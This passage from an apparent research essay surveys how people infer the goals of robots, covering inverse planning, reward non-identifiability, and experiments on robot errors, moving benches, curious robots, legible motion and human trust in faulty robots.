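People nonetheless judge one another's goals all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People can't get these beliefs from observation alone.

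One such assumption, that agents usually choose the better option, fixes the sign of β and rules out the self-defeating robot. But it covers only some kinds of failure. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) distinguishes mistaken goals, poor plans and slips in carrying out an action, and notes that the usual noise model accounts only for low-level slips. A person who plans badly can make a series of wrong moves that have little in common with random noise.

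Observers can infer an agent's goals better with a specific model of how it plans. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, assumed that agents plan a little, act, and then plan again. Their program could infer goals accurately even when agents failed or had to backtrack, because its model accounted for agents with limited foresight sometimes reaching dead ends. But this works only if the agent plans that way. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the relationship between human preferences and behaviour is very complex, so a simple model of it will be wrong to some degree.

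Another way to infer an agent's purpose is to look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who stays in a hand against Bob. She may want the money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and think he will win because he seems confident. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both lead to the same decision. If Alice were a program, an engineer could check whether it calculated its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

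Inferring a robot's purpose from its program works only if the parts of the program mean what their names suggest, and the values in a neural network have no names. Researchers can sometimes work out what the values represent, but they may still not know what the robot is pursuing. Jiang and colleagues could identify the requested object from a policy's internal values while the robot reached for a different one.

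### What the observer doesn't know about robots

People can draw on their own experience to interpret what other people do. They know roughly how far another person can reach, what that person can see and which movements are tiring. They probably also grew up among people who did everyday things, such as clearing tables, for the same reasons they do. Thellman and colleagues warn that expertise in judging people doesn't necessarily extend to robots. In 2012, Admoni and Scassellati noted that most participants in their laboratory's experiments had no experience of what real robots could do. Far more people have since seen robots in videos, but companies choose which videos to release.

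An observer who doesn't know a robot's abilities can mistake a limitation for a choice. In Baker and colleagues' maze model, standing still makes sense only for a figure that has reached its goal. Someone who reasons this way about the BEHAVIOR robot that froze after a missed grasp would conclude that it had finished, when it was stuck.

Movements that are awkward for people can be easy for a robot with a different body, so people may misread why it makes them. Suppose a wheeled robot reverses out of a room. Before seeing this, a visitor thought there was a 95% chance that it was simply leaving and a 5% chance that it was keeping its cameras on her. A robot that was watching her would reverse 90% of the time. She assumes that reversing is as awkward for the robot as it is for people, and takes 3 units more effort than turning round. With β at 1, a robot that was simply leaving would then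 reverse only about 5% of the time, so she puts the chance that it is watching her at 50%. But if reversing takes the robot no more effort than turning round, it would reverse half the time when simply leaving, and the chance that it is watching her is only about 9%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how misjudging the effort a movement takes can make someone too suspicious of a robot's purpose.

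People can correct such mistakes with experience. *Beyond rationality* reports that people quickly learn an individual's odd ways of moving and discount them when interpreting its actions. The owner of the wheeled robot would probably stop noticing that it reverses. A visitor would lack the owner's experience, and a software update could make that experience out of date.

People can also misjudge what a robot perceives. Baker and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that the figure knows everything about its surroundings, and a person watching a robot may similarly assume that it knows about everything in front of its cameras. A robot may hit a vase because its depth sensor misjudged the distance, or because its policy relied on joint positions and hardly used the images. To a person who assumes the robot knew the vase was there, the collision looks careless or deliberate.

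People's shared upbringing gives them expectations about what others are trying to do. The visitor thinks of filling and tidying because people do those things with bowls. Her guesses have some basis, since a robot's training data may include thousands of hours of people doing these things. But the data also contain operators' habits, failed runs and recordings that end with the robot doing nothing, and she has no reason to consider any of these as explanations.

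A robot may also have no goal at all. Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2016), in *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, point out that people too often act without rational planning, from habits that past rewards have reinforced. Models of inverse planning can allow for this by including habits among the possible causes of an action. For a robot trained only to copy demonstrations, the third row of the table, fixed responses with no reward, may be the most accurate description, though Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of explanation degenerate because it is absurd as an account of a human.

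The operators whose movements the robot copied presumably pushed in the chairs because they wanted a tidy room. Someone who watches the robot and infers that it prefers tidiness may be mistaking the operators' purpose for the robot's. They might then wrongly expect the robot to adjust if someone moves a chair.

People may be most inclined to infer a purpose when they have the least evidence for one. Van der Woerdt and Haselager write that people attribute mental states especially when an agent behaves unpredictably or looks like someone they could connect with socially. A humanoid robot that does something nobody taught it meets both conditions. Separate experiments on observers test how strongly people respond to real robots.

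### If the guess predicts well, does it matter?

On one defence of the intentional stance, a person is justified in treating a robot as if it had goals whenever doing so helps her predict its behaviour, whether or not it really has a hidden goal. Thellman and colleagues add that the behaviour of complex robots will often be difficult or impossible to predict from their design, so people may have only the intentional stance to rely on.

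This defence considerably weakens Armstrong and Mindermann's result. All the pairs in their table predict the same behaviour in every situation, so someone who only wants to know what the robot will do next can use whichever pair is easiest to think about and ignore the rest. The choice matters if she wants to help the robot achieve its goal, or to decide whether it meant to do something.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows the agent's complete policy, whereas a visitor watching a robot has seen only a few of its actions. Many explanations fit those actions but predict different next ones. For example, "it wants the coin" predicted the behaviour of CoinRun's agent well until the researchers moved the coin.

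Predictions can also succeed for one part of an action and fail for another. In Chen and colleagues' swapped-object tests, someone could have used the intentional stance to predict how π0.5's arm would approach its target but not which target it would choose. Prediction is easier for Dennett's chess player because her opponent's goal stays the same from game to game.

The defence therefore justifies a prediction only in the kinds of situation where similar predictions have come true. Robots surprise people most outside those situations, where an observer's past success is little evidence that her next prediction will be right.

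### Working out the meaning together

Theory of mind is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing mental states. In *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics*, Jung (2026) argues that robotics has relied too heavily on it, and that an observer who only watches is a poor model of most social life. Jung questions three assumptions behind theory of mind: that meaning starts in hidden states and is then expressed in behaviour, that people understand behaviour by inference, and that an uninvolved observer has everything needed to interpret it.

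Drawing on research into how conversations unfold, Jung proposes that a movement has only "meaning potential" until someone responds. In his example, someone waves in a hallway. If a passer-by waves back, the two of them have made the wave a greeting. If she stops and asks what is wrong, it may become a call for help. On the usual account, by contrast, the passer-by sees the wave, infers an intention to greet, and waves back.

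The same could happen at the table if the robot lifts the paper and its owner says, "Yes, the grapes go in there." If the robot then reaches for the grapes, the lift becomes the first step in filling the bowl, whatever caused it. If it puts the paper back, the owner can ask again or take over. Jung recommends that designers treat a robot's actions partly as probes, which suggest an interpretation that the person can correct. He would also look for legibility, or how quickly a motion shows its goal, more in the exchange between person and robot than in the shape of the movement.

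Jung's argument is conceptual, with no new experiment, and one of his examples fits it awkwardly. He cites work by Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues on self-driving cars as evidence that machines can interact well by modelling social dynamics instead of internal states. But their car used inverse planning to interact with a human driver. It predicted her actions by treating her as an approximately optimal planner, with a reward that the researchers had obtained through inverse reinforcement learning.

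The two approaches are more compatible than the contrast suggests, and Jung says he doesn't want to dismiss theory of mind. An owner who speaks to the robot or moves the bowl creates a situation in which the robot would act differently depending on which explanation is right. This gives her better evidence than watching would, much as moving the chairs did for the engineer. But interaction cannot change the cause of a past action. If the robot lifted the paper because of a recorded habit, the owner's remark about grapes may give the action a use but won't remove the habit.

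Interaction also takes time and requires a robot that responds. A bystander may only glance at a robot arm as she walks past, but she will still draw a conclusion from what she sees. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that people can revise their view of someone's mental state after seeing even a single action. Jung's account gives the bystander little help, because she has not yet interacted with the robot.

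A person near a robot arm can decide whether to step back without knowing what the arm is for. She needs to know where it could be in the next second, and its reach, speed and direction are better evidence of that than any guess about its purpose. This reasoning is closer to Dennett's physical stance, and it works only until the policy's next prediction, which may send the arm somewhere else.

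## What do people conclude when a robot does something unexpected?

By 2010, psychologists had evidence that people see more of a mind in a machine when they can't predict it. Adam Waytz and colleagues reported that people whose computers malfunctioned often were more likely to say the computer seemed to have a mind of its own. In other studies, people who read descriptions of gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels, attributed more human qualities to the ones that sounded unpredictable. The researchers suggest that people want to understand and control their surroundings, and that treating a machine as if it had intentions makes it seem easier to understand.

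But people also say "a mind of its own" about anything that doesn't do what they want. Someone who says it about a laptop may mean only that the laptop keeps crashing. Reading about a gadget is also different from standing next to a robot. Experiments with robots suggest that some surprises look much more deliberate than others.

### Which surprises look deliberate?

In 2010, Elaine Short and colleagues had people play rock-paper-scissors against a humanoid robot. With some players, the robot announced that it had won rounds it had lost. With others, it changed its hand after seeing theirs. People attributed more mental states to the robot when it cheated in either way than when it played fairly, but they tended to blame the false announcement on a malfunction and to see the changed hand as cheating.

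The robot that changed its hand also moved more, which could have made it look more alive. Alexandru Litoiu and colleagues tested this in 2015 with 83 people. Their robot changed its hand with every player. With some, the change turned the robot's loss into a win, and with others it turned a win into a loss or produced a tie. People were more likely to report the change when the robot cheated to win, and far more likely to protest aloud. Movement alone can't explain this difference. People seem to notice who gains from a surprise, although a robot clearing a table has less to gain than one playing a game.

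In *Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots*, Zerka (2023) asked participants to judge whether ordinary actions described in short sentences, such as "He burnt the meal", were intentional or accidental. Each sentence appeared with a picture of a man called Robert, a mechanical-looking robot or a very human-looking one. Some participants had 2.4 seconds to answer, because Evelyn Rosset had found in 2008 that people in a hurry more often judge ambiguous actions to be intentional. Rosset concluded that people assume by default that an action is intentional and need extra thought to see it as an accident.

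Zerka found that, for ambiguous actions usually considered accidental, people's bias towards seeing intention was at least as strong for robots as for humans. Zerka suggests this is because people think of a robot as a deliberate, programmed machine, rather than as something with a mind. If a robot burns a meal, they may reason that it was programmed to, so the burning was no accident.

That reasoning is closer to Dennett's design stance than to his intentional stance, although both lead people to answer "intentional". The reasoning would also mislead someone watching a robot with a learned policy, because no programmer wrote its movements.

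The participants saw only a sentence and a still picture, so they had to imagine the accident. Burning a meal may also seem stranger for a robot than for a man. Zerka describes an earlier study in which Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle asked 239 people about 78 behaviours, to find ones that people see as similarly intentional, surprising and desirable in humans and robots. They recommended only 29 for experiments that compare the two.

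People may also use an action's consequences to judge whether it was intentional. In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe told people about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme and doesn't care how it will affect the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Researchers call this difference the Knobe effect.

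Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested the effect with a human, a humanoid robot and an android (a robot made to look like a person). They found it for the human and the android but not for the humanoid. They suggest that the effect becomes more relevant as robots become more human-like. However, these results don't by themselves show that people judged the two robots differently, because the effect for the humanoid could have been slightly smaller and just missed the statistical threshold.

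Esposito, Rossi and Rossi conclude from earlier studies that people often explain robot mistakes as deliberate choices, but that nobody yet knows whether this depends on how human the robot looks. They expect a humanoid appearance to strengthen the tendency, and a mechanical one to make people attribute mistakes to accidents or the robot's design.

### A breakdown that nobody planned

In most experiments on robot errors, the researchers stage the error. A real error interrupted an experiment at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, a home where people can try out robots. Researchers wanted to know whether 38 participants would respond differently if a wheeled robot called Fetch sped up and slowed down more gradually. The robot collected cups from two people and carried the cups to the kitchen, repeating the task four times for each participant.

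On about one trip in twelve, the robot had trouble finding a route. It stood still and tilted its head up and down, which moved a depth camera, while its navigation program kept calculating. If the program found no route within 25 seconds, a scripted recovery routine turned the robot on the spot. Thirty-one of the 38 participants saw at least one problem. The robot got stuck 25 times with gradual speed changes and 8 times with ordinary ones, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

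After each round, participants wrote comments on how the robot had handled the task. Several explained the pauses as extra care. One man found the robot less predictable when it paused, but also safer, because he thought it was scanning the room more thoroughly. Others thought it was confused, slow to decide or unable to sense its surroundings properly. One woman enjoyed what she saw as a little twirl, another thought the robot had lost control, and a third participant wanted to go over and check on it.

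Some of these guesses were partly right, since the robot was moving its camera and its program was trying to choose a route. But the people who thought the robot was being extra careful had mistaken a failing calculation for a sensible precaution. They would presumably have expected it to be especially reliable after a long pause, when it was more likely to start turning in a circle.

The camera movements also confused people. Some saw them as nods, while others wondered why the robot never looked up at them. Several expected it to reach for the cup because it had an arm, which the researchers had disabled for safety.

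The researchers never asked directly about the pauses, and they sorted the written comments into themes afterwards, so their counts don't show how many people held each view. But the participants were in the same room as a robot that really had gone wrong, and they disagreed about whether it was being careful or failing.

### Moving benches in a library arcade

Passers-by disagreed even more about a moving bench. For *Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator*, Yu, Balci and colleagues (2026) put three box-shaped benches, two of them with hidden wheels, in the covered arcade outside a university library. When people appeared, a researcher behind reflective glass started a recorded routine. One bench rolled across the arcade at 18 cm per second and lined up with the others. The two at the ends then turned inwards by about 20 degrees, to invite people to sit and look at a nearby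 sculpture.

The researchers started the routine 98 times. It went completely unnoticed on 14 occasions, and on 33 somebody sat down. They also held 55 short interviews, all but one with groups, about what people thought the benches were doing. The categories overlap, and some people gave other answers:

| Interpretation | Number who gave it | What was really happening |
|---|---|---|
| The benches are a work of art | 12 | They were part of an experiment |
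| A bench is returning to its place or joining the others | 11 | It did join the others, by following a recording |
| The benches are responding to us | 11 | A hidden researcher had started them because people were there |
| The benches are drawing attention to the sculpture | 11 | The designers intended this |
| The benches deliver library books | 5 | They carried nothing |
| The wind is moving a bench | 2 | The bench had a motor |

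People who thought the benches were responding to them were right that their arrival had caused the movement, but the benches had not detected them. A person who believed the bench had detected her might also expect it to stop before it hit her. People's views of the bench's purpose depended partly on which way they were walking. Some people facing the moving bench said it was coming towards them, while others walking in the same direction as the bench said it was following them.

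People agreed much more when the researchers gave them a situation to imagine. In an earlier trial, they asked 35 participants to imagine situations such as looking for somewhere to sit. A bench then approached, rocked back and forth, and moved to a new spot. Twenty-nine participants understood this as an invitation to follow it and sit there. The prompt had already suggested a likely purpose, so their agreement is weak evidence of how clear the movement would be to a stranger. Even with the prompt, nine people were unsure why the bench had chosen that spot. In another part of the trial, a bench moved forward and wiggled to get strangers talking to each other. One participant objected to being nudged to socialise and asked, "Why does the bench want to tell me what to do?"

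Visitors also used the setting to explain what they saw. The library often displays artworks, so some visitors thought they were looking at another one. Similarly, if a robot moved its arms unnecessarily, people in a theatre might think it was performing, while people in a hospital might think it was faulty.

### Curious or incompetent?

The same unexpected action can improve one impression of a robot and damage another. Walker, Weatherwax and colleagues (2020), in *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot that Performs Off-Task Actions*, studied a robot that looks in boxes and reports what they contain. They began with a simple model of curiosity, in which the robot's reward for each action is

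R = R_int + R_task + R_step

R_task rewards the robot for delivering the requested information. R_int rewards it for looking in any box whose contents it doesn't know, and R_step subtracts a little for each step. Suppose that the robot earns 3 points for looking in an unknown box and loses 1 for each step. If it maximises its total reward, it will take two extra steps to look in an unknown box, because it gains a point overall, but it won't take four. Both choices follow from its reward, but someone who asked about a single box sees only that the robot sometimes wanders off.

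The researchers used the model to choose behaviours, then filmed a small home robot called Kuri performing them. They showed the videos to 264 people online in three experiments. In every video, a man asked the robot to check one of eight numbered boxes. In some, the robot went straight to that box, looked inside and returned to report the contents. In others, it also looked in a second box without saying why.

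In the first experiment, 72 people gave the direct robot an average of 4.30 out of 5 for competence. Robots that made a detour scored between 3.46 and 3.67 for competence, but 3.59 to 3.76 for curiosity, compared with 3.10 for the direct robot. The distance to the extra box made no reliable difference, and neither did whether the robot checked it before or after the requested one. In the third experiment, with 120 people, the detour again lowered competence scores, from 4.36 to 3.42, and raised curiosity scores, from 2.80 to 3.98.

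In written comments, some people blamed an error and others said the robot was distracted or had decided for itself to look in another box. One person worried that if the robot had looked in two boxes, it might have reported the contents of the wrong one. This is a sensible reason to trust the robot less, and it doesn't require assuming anything about its mind.

In another 72-person experiment, Walker and colleagues kept the robot's movements the same but changed the request the man next posted on a whiteboard. When he happened to ask for the extra box, the robot's competence score rose from 3.56 to 3.79. One participant thought the robot had checked the box ahead of time, while another suspected a coincidence. Even then, the detour looked less competent than going straight to the box.

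An owner who happened to want her blocks sorted might think GEN-1.5 had anticipated her wishes, but she couldn't tell from the result alone why it sorted them.

People can also miss odd behaviour. In one video, the robot looked at a rubbish bin instead of a second box, and only 13 of the 72 viewers mentioned the bin. This may explain why they rated that robot slightly more competent than the one that checked an extra box.

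The studies probably exaggerate how readily people would think of curiosity unprompted. Participants rated the robot on a scale from "incurious" to "curious", and each person saw the direct robot as well as the wandering ones, which made the difference obvious. The robot also beeped differently when it checked an extra box, which suggested that it knew the check was not part of its job. A robot foundation model that drifts towards the wrong box might not give any such hint.

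### A real purpose that many people missed

People can also miss a purpose that designers built into a robot's behaviour. In *For You, Not for Everyone* (Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven, 2026), a small robot taught Japanese words to 40 adults in individual lessons. Partway through each lesson, another person came in and sat about two metres away. The robot then made two scripted jokes at the learner's expense, one about pronunciation and one about handwriting.

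With 20 of the learners, the robot said the jokes aloud. With the other 20, it was programmed to sweep its head from side to side to look for the other person, then turn its body and screen away from that person and show the joke silently to the learner. This was meant to keep the criticism private.

Everyone in this second group said the robot had looked around, but only 12 of the 20 thought it had noticed the other person. Six were unsure and two said it had not. Two people chosen at random from the group would have given the same answer 43% of the time. Because the group was small, the share of similar people who would say the robot had noticed could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%.

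The 12 were right about what the robot was designed to do. The researchers had checked beforehand that the system could detect someone in that seat, but they didn't keep its detection records, so they can't confirm that it worked in every lesson. One learner wrote that the robot turned "for no reason", but elsewhere suggested it might be looking for other people.

People can be wrong about what a robot did as well as why it did it. In the group that heard the jokes aloud, 6 of the 20 people reported that the robot had looked around, although its program did not include searching the room. One said it had been looking at the learner's paper, and another thought it was trying to seem more interactive. Nine also reported a change in its behaviour, but some of them meant its sarcasm, which really was new.

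### Watching a robot learn

*Can You See How I Learn?* (Hilpert, Hou and colleagues, 2025) came closer to studying learned behaviour. The researchers trained simulated agents by reinforcement learning and showed people how the agents moved at different stages of training. In the first study, nine people watched a character learn to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes.

The agent kept a table of numbers, Q(s, a), which estimated the future reward for making move a from square s. After each move, it updated the number using the standard rule

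Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

r is the reward it just received, s′ is the square it reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest estimate for any move from there. The learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. If an estimate starts at 0, α is 0.1 and the move reaches the exit for a reward of 1, the estimate rises to 0.1. Over many attempts, higher estimates spread backwards along routes that lead to the exit.

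The observers described the agent in richer terms, saying that it remembered where the holes were, realised its mistakes and wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible. Hilpert and colleagues point out that the reward didn't mention safety. Still, a fall ended the attempt before the agent could earn anything, so training favoured routes around the holes. An observer who thought the agent was being careful could predict many of its moves correctly, but would probably be wrong if the researchers changed the game so that the agent could fall in, climb out without penalty and carry on.

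The questions encouraged these descriptions because the researchers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the character on the screen was an elf. For a second study, they replaced the elf with a cleaning robot that had to avoid vases, and added a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. Thirty-four people watched early, middle and late stages of training and answered questions about each robot's goals, knowledge, decisions and learning.

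Observers were good at judging how much the robots had learned. Their estimates rose over time and reflected which robot was learning faster at each stage. They were less reliable at explaining how the robots learned. Some mentioned trial and error or rewards, which was broadly right. But one thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into four quadrants and worked through them, although its method had no such step. Observers explicitly mentioned machine learning or reinforcement learning in only eight of the 1,105 coded statements.

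This study can't show whether people would have worked out the robots' goals unaided, because the researchers explained the tasks and rewards beforehand. They also asked what goals each robot had, which assumes that it had some. A few people still said the robot seemed to have no goal, mostly when they watched the early stages.

None of the robots in these experiments ran a robot foundation model. Hilpert's agents started with no skills and practised a single task, so their early mistakes looked clumsy and random. A VLA may move smoothly while doing the wrong job, which gives an observer fewer signs that anything is wrong. To test how people interpret this, researchers could show them unedited rollouts, including failures, and ask them to predict what the robot will do if someone moves an object. They could then run the same policy with the object moved and count the correct predictions.

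### Belief or a manner of speaking?

Someone who says a robot was confused may believe it had a confused mind, or may just find the word convenient. Many participants at Robot House wrote that the robot "seemed" or "felt" a certain way, and the researchers could not tell how literally to take them.

In 2008, Susan Fussell and colleagues compared how people describe a particular robot with what they believe about such robots. People read a transcript of an interview that a robot had supposedly conducted, then described the robot using plenty of human terms. When the researchers later asked whether such a robot could have moods, attitudes and feelings, people mostly said no. So a person's description of one encounter can make her seem to believe much more about robots than she would accept on reflection.

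The tutoring experiment also shows that ratings can differ from beliefs. Learners who received the jokes silently gave the robot an average of 5.84 out of 7 for awareness of their privacy, compared with 3.36 from those who heard them aloud. Of the 20 learners who received the jokes silently, 12 thought the robot had noticed the other person. Even if all 12 gave it a 7, the other eight must have averaged at least 4.1. On average, then, learners who weren't convinced that the robot had noticed anyone still rated it higher than the group who heard the jokes aloud.

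This may be consistent. One of the four questions asked whether the robot gave its feedback privately, and a person could agree with that just because nobody else could see the screen. So a high score for "privacy awareness" doesn't show that people believed the robot was aware of anything.

Asking people for predictions would help to separate what they believe from loose speech. Someone who really believes that Fetch paused to check its surroundings should expect longer pauses in a crowded room than in an empty one. If she was only speaking loosely, she may not expect any difference. Researchers could also watch what people do when acting on a wrong belief could leave them worse off.

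### Does the interpretation change what people do?

Some passers-by at the library acted on their interpretation of the benches. Yu and colleagues report that two people thought the wind was blowing a bench away and blocked it with a leg to save it. Others blocked a bench to see whether it would detect them and stop. In three cases, the bench kept pushing against the person's leg before it stopped. Twelve people said they sat down to see whether the bench would move, and seven lifted their feet so that it could carry them.

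These people treated the robot's abilities as unknown and tested them with their own bodies. That was fairly safe with a bench moving at 18 cm per second, but it would be much less safe with an industrial arm. Seven others avoided the uncertainty by choosing to sit on the middle bench after noticing that it had no wheels.

Someone can also lose confidence in a robot and still do what it asks. In 2015, Maha Salem and colleagues invited 40 people to Robot House to spend time with a robot that either worked properly or made obvious mistakes. The robot then asked them to do strange things, such as pour orange juice on a plant or throw away someone's unopened letters, and many agreed. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and less trustworthy, but its mistakes had little effect on whether they complied.

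The researchers suspected that some people complied because they knew they were in an experiment and assumed nothing bad could happen. If so, they were trusting the researchers more than the robot. Someone who gets the same request from a robot at home has no such reassurance and would be risking her own plant.

In 2016, Paul Robinette and colleagues tried to make the risk feel more real. A robot led each of 26 people to a meeting room, but for half of them it went into the wrong room first. A few minutes later, artificial smoke filled the hallway and an alarm sounded. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although people could have left the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make a mistake.

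With only 13 people in that half, the true share who would follow could be as low as about 75%, which is still very high. In the same group's earlier computer simulations, however, people were much less likely to follow a robot after it had made a mistake. This difference is a good reason to be careful with studies that use videos and online questionnaires, including several of those above, because what people say they would do about a faulty robot may not predict what they do when one is in front of them and they have to decide quickly.

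The experiment doesn't show why people followed the robot. They may have believed it knew of a better exit, or guessed that the emergency was staged and that following the robot was part of the study. The robot also carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, which could have mattered more than its earlier performance. In small follow-up tests, the researchers made it less and less sensible to follow the robot. Even when it pointed to a dark room with no visible way out, most people did not leave by the door they had entered through.

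## Can robots make unfamiliar actions easier to understand?

Designers can help people understand a robot's unfamiliar actions by changing how it moves, showing them examples of its behaviour in advance, or displaying what it is about to do. Changing the movement is the oldest of these ideas.

### A clear reach and an expected one

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two qualities that people easily confuse. Legible motion lets an observer infer the robot's goal quickly and confidently. Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two depend on inferences in opposite directions:

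I_L(ξ_{S→Q}) = G  and  I_P(G) = ξ_{S→G}

Here ξ_{S→Q} is the path of the robot's hand from its start S to its current position Q, and G is the goal. I_L maps the path so far to a goal, and I_P maps a goal to a whole path.

To calculate either one, the researchers assume that people expect efficient movement, as in inverse planning. A path ξ with cost C[ξ] has a predictability of e^(−C[ξ]), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. In a simplified form, the observer's belief about the goal is

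P(G | ξ_{S→Q}) ∝ P(G) × e^(−(C[ξ_{S→Q}] + V_G(Q) − V_G(S)))

V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of reaching G from Q. The bracket therefore measures how much of a detour the robot has made if G is its goal. A path is more legible when the true goal becomes probable sooner.

Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of a robot's hand, one 10 cm to the left and the other 10 cm to the right. An observer thinks both cups are equally likely goals and expects short paths, so that each extra 5 cm makes a path about 2.7 times less probable. If the robot reaches straight for the right-hand cup, she will be 71% sure of the goal when the hand is halfway there, 20 cm forward. If the hand instead swings out to 12 cm right of centre by that point, she will be 87% sure. But this clearer path is about 2 cm longer, and someone who already knew the goal would find it about 35% less probable than the straight one.

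For the user test in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) showed 432 people online videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a person whose head was out of frame. Some people imagined and drew the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong guess scored nothing, and a right guess scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for legible paths and 5.73 for predictable ones, compared with 2.5 expected from random guessing. The difference is real but small, and the type of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

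The predictable path matched expectations better for the dot and the person, but not for HERB. When asked how they thought HERB would reach for the object, five more people gave five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would have to come from the side to avoid knocking over the other object. Another expected HERB to move one joint at a time. A designer who wants HERB to move predictably would have to know what the person watching expects.

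Exaggeration also stops helping at some point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the researchers capped the cost of the dot's path at different levels. Legibility rose up to a cap of 40, then levelled off. The researchers also showed 90 other people a video that stopped halfway. Those who saw a path with a cap of 320 were less confident about the goal than those who saw one with a cap of 40, and more inclined to think the dot was heading for neither object.

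The surroundings can also limit legibility. If three cups stand in a row, the clearest way to reach for the middle one is straight ahead, because a swing to either side suggests a different cup. The planner may also move the hand closer to a nearby obstacle than people expect to make the goal clear, which would not be worth the risk if the obstacle were someone's arm.

A more basic limit for learned behaviour is that the planner needs to know the robot's goal and the alternatives the observer is considering. Nobody gave the household robot the goal of pushing in the chairs, so no planner could have exaggerated its movement to make that goal clear. Using the owner's instruction as the goal could mislead observers. In the swapped-object tests, π0.5 often went for an object nobody had asked for. If a planner had exaggerated the start of the reach towards the requested object, observers would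 have expected the robot to take that object when it was about to go for another.

### Showing a failed attempt

A robot that cannot do its task may stop before anyone can tell what the task was. *Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents movements designed to show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't. For example, if a cup is too heavy to lift, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow.

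A program finds this movement by minimising

Σ_b d(Δ_b, x_d − x_f)

plus a penalty for jerky movement. The point x_f is where the hand is stuck, x_d is where it should have gone, and Δ_b is how far another part of the robot, b, moves. The function d is low when the two movements point the same way and the body part moves far enough to notice. The elbow, shoulder and base therefore imitate what the hand would have done. The researchers also tried making the joints imitate a successful lift, but this lowered the elbow, and the robot no longer looked as if it was lifting anything.

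In a test of the method, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. In half the videos, the robot made three of these attempts. In the other half, it used the best existing automatic method, approaching the object and backing away three times. Of the people who saw the attempts, 95% picked the correct goal from four options, compared with 60% of the others. The true cause of the failure also moved from about third place to second in people's rankings of possible causes. The attempts helped most when the robot was pushing a shelf. With the cup, people could largely guess the goal from the reach alone.

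People also rated the robot that made attempts as more trustworthy and a better teammate, although both robots had failed completely. Kwon and colleagues hoped that understanding one failure better would help people judge what the robot could do in other tasks, but they didn't ask anyone to make such a judgement, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was justified.

The method would not have helped the BEHAVIOR robot that stood still with an empty gripper. It covers only cases where the hand cannot move an object any further, not failures of grasping or perception. It also requires the robot to detect that it has failed and identify what success would have looked like, and a policy that freezes in an unfamiliar state may not be able to do either.

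### Choosing examples to teach people

An owner could learn about a robot before it surprises her. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) studied how to choose which examples to show her. Their robot was a simulated car on a three-lane road with one other car. Its reward was a weighted sum of features such as acceleration and distance from the other car, and the weights determined whether it drove aggressively or cautiously. The researchers assumed that people watching the car infer these weights by inverse planning.

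A perfect learner could identify the right set of weights from one example, because every other set would have produced a slightly different path. Real people can't see such small differences, so the most successful model in the study assumes that a person rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a visibly different path. A program then chooses the driving situations that would teach such a person the most.

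In each new situation, 161 attentive participants saw four possible paths, picked the one they thought the car would take, and rated their confidence. Examples from the best model worked better than the single example meant for a perfect learner, but not clearly better than situations chosen at random. Showing more examples made no difference by itself.

The most useful finding was that participants who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, were worse at predicting when it would merge behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Apparently, they had concluded that it always merged in front. When Huang and colleagues made sure that the examples covered every strategy, their method finally did better than randomly chosen situations, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons).

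Someone who has watched videos of a robot recovering from five dropped washers, and has never seen it fail to recover, may predict its next mishap worse than someone who has seen no videos. A VLA trained on demonstrations has no list of reward weights to teach people, but its developers could still choose pairs of runs that show where its behaviour changes. For example, one run could show the robot fetching a cup from its usual place, and the other could show it reaching for that same place after someone has moved the cup.

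### Putting the next step on a screen

Some current models already produce text and pictures that a robot could display. Besides the owner's request, π0.7 can take a short text describing its next step and pictures of the result. Ai and colleagues note that "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how the arm should grasp the handle. The pictures fill in such details because they show what each camera, including those on the robot's wrists, should see once the step is complete.

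On a screen, the text and picture could be quite helpful to a bystander. If the robot has started towards the fridge, she can read that it is going to open the door, and the picture may show that the door will end up where she is standing. She doesn't have to guess the robot's goal from a curved reach. The text and picture also don't depend on a list of alternatives, so they could in principle describe a step she would never have thought of.

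π0.7 takes the text and the picture as inputs and outputs the movement. During training, the developers randomly left out parts of the prompt so that the policy could work with whatever parts it received. It can therefore move without a picture, and when there is one, the movement may not match it. The image generator may draw a grasp that the arm can't manage, or the scene may change while the next picture is being generated. A strong pattern in the training data may also override the text, as it did when robots fetched the usual object.

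Even an accurate picture of the open door doesn't show the elbow that swings through the room while the robot opens it. Someone deciding whether to step back would find a display of the next second of planned arm movement more useful, although the policy may replace that plan before the second is over.

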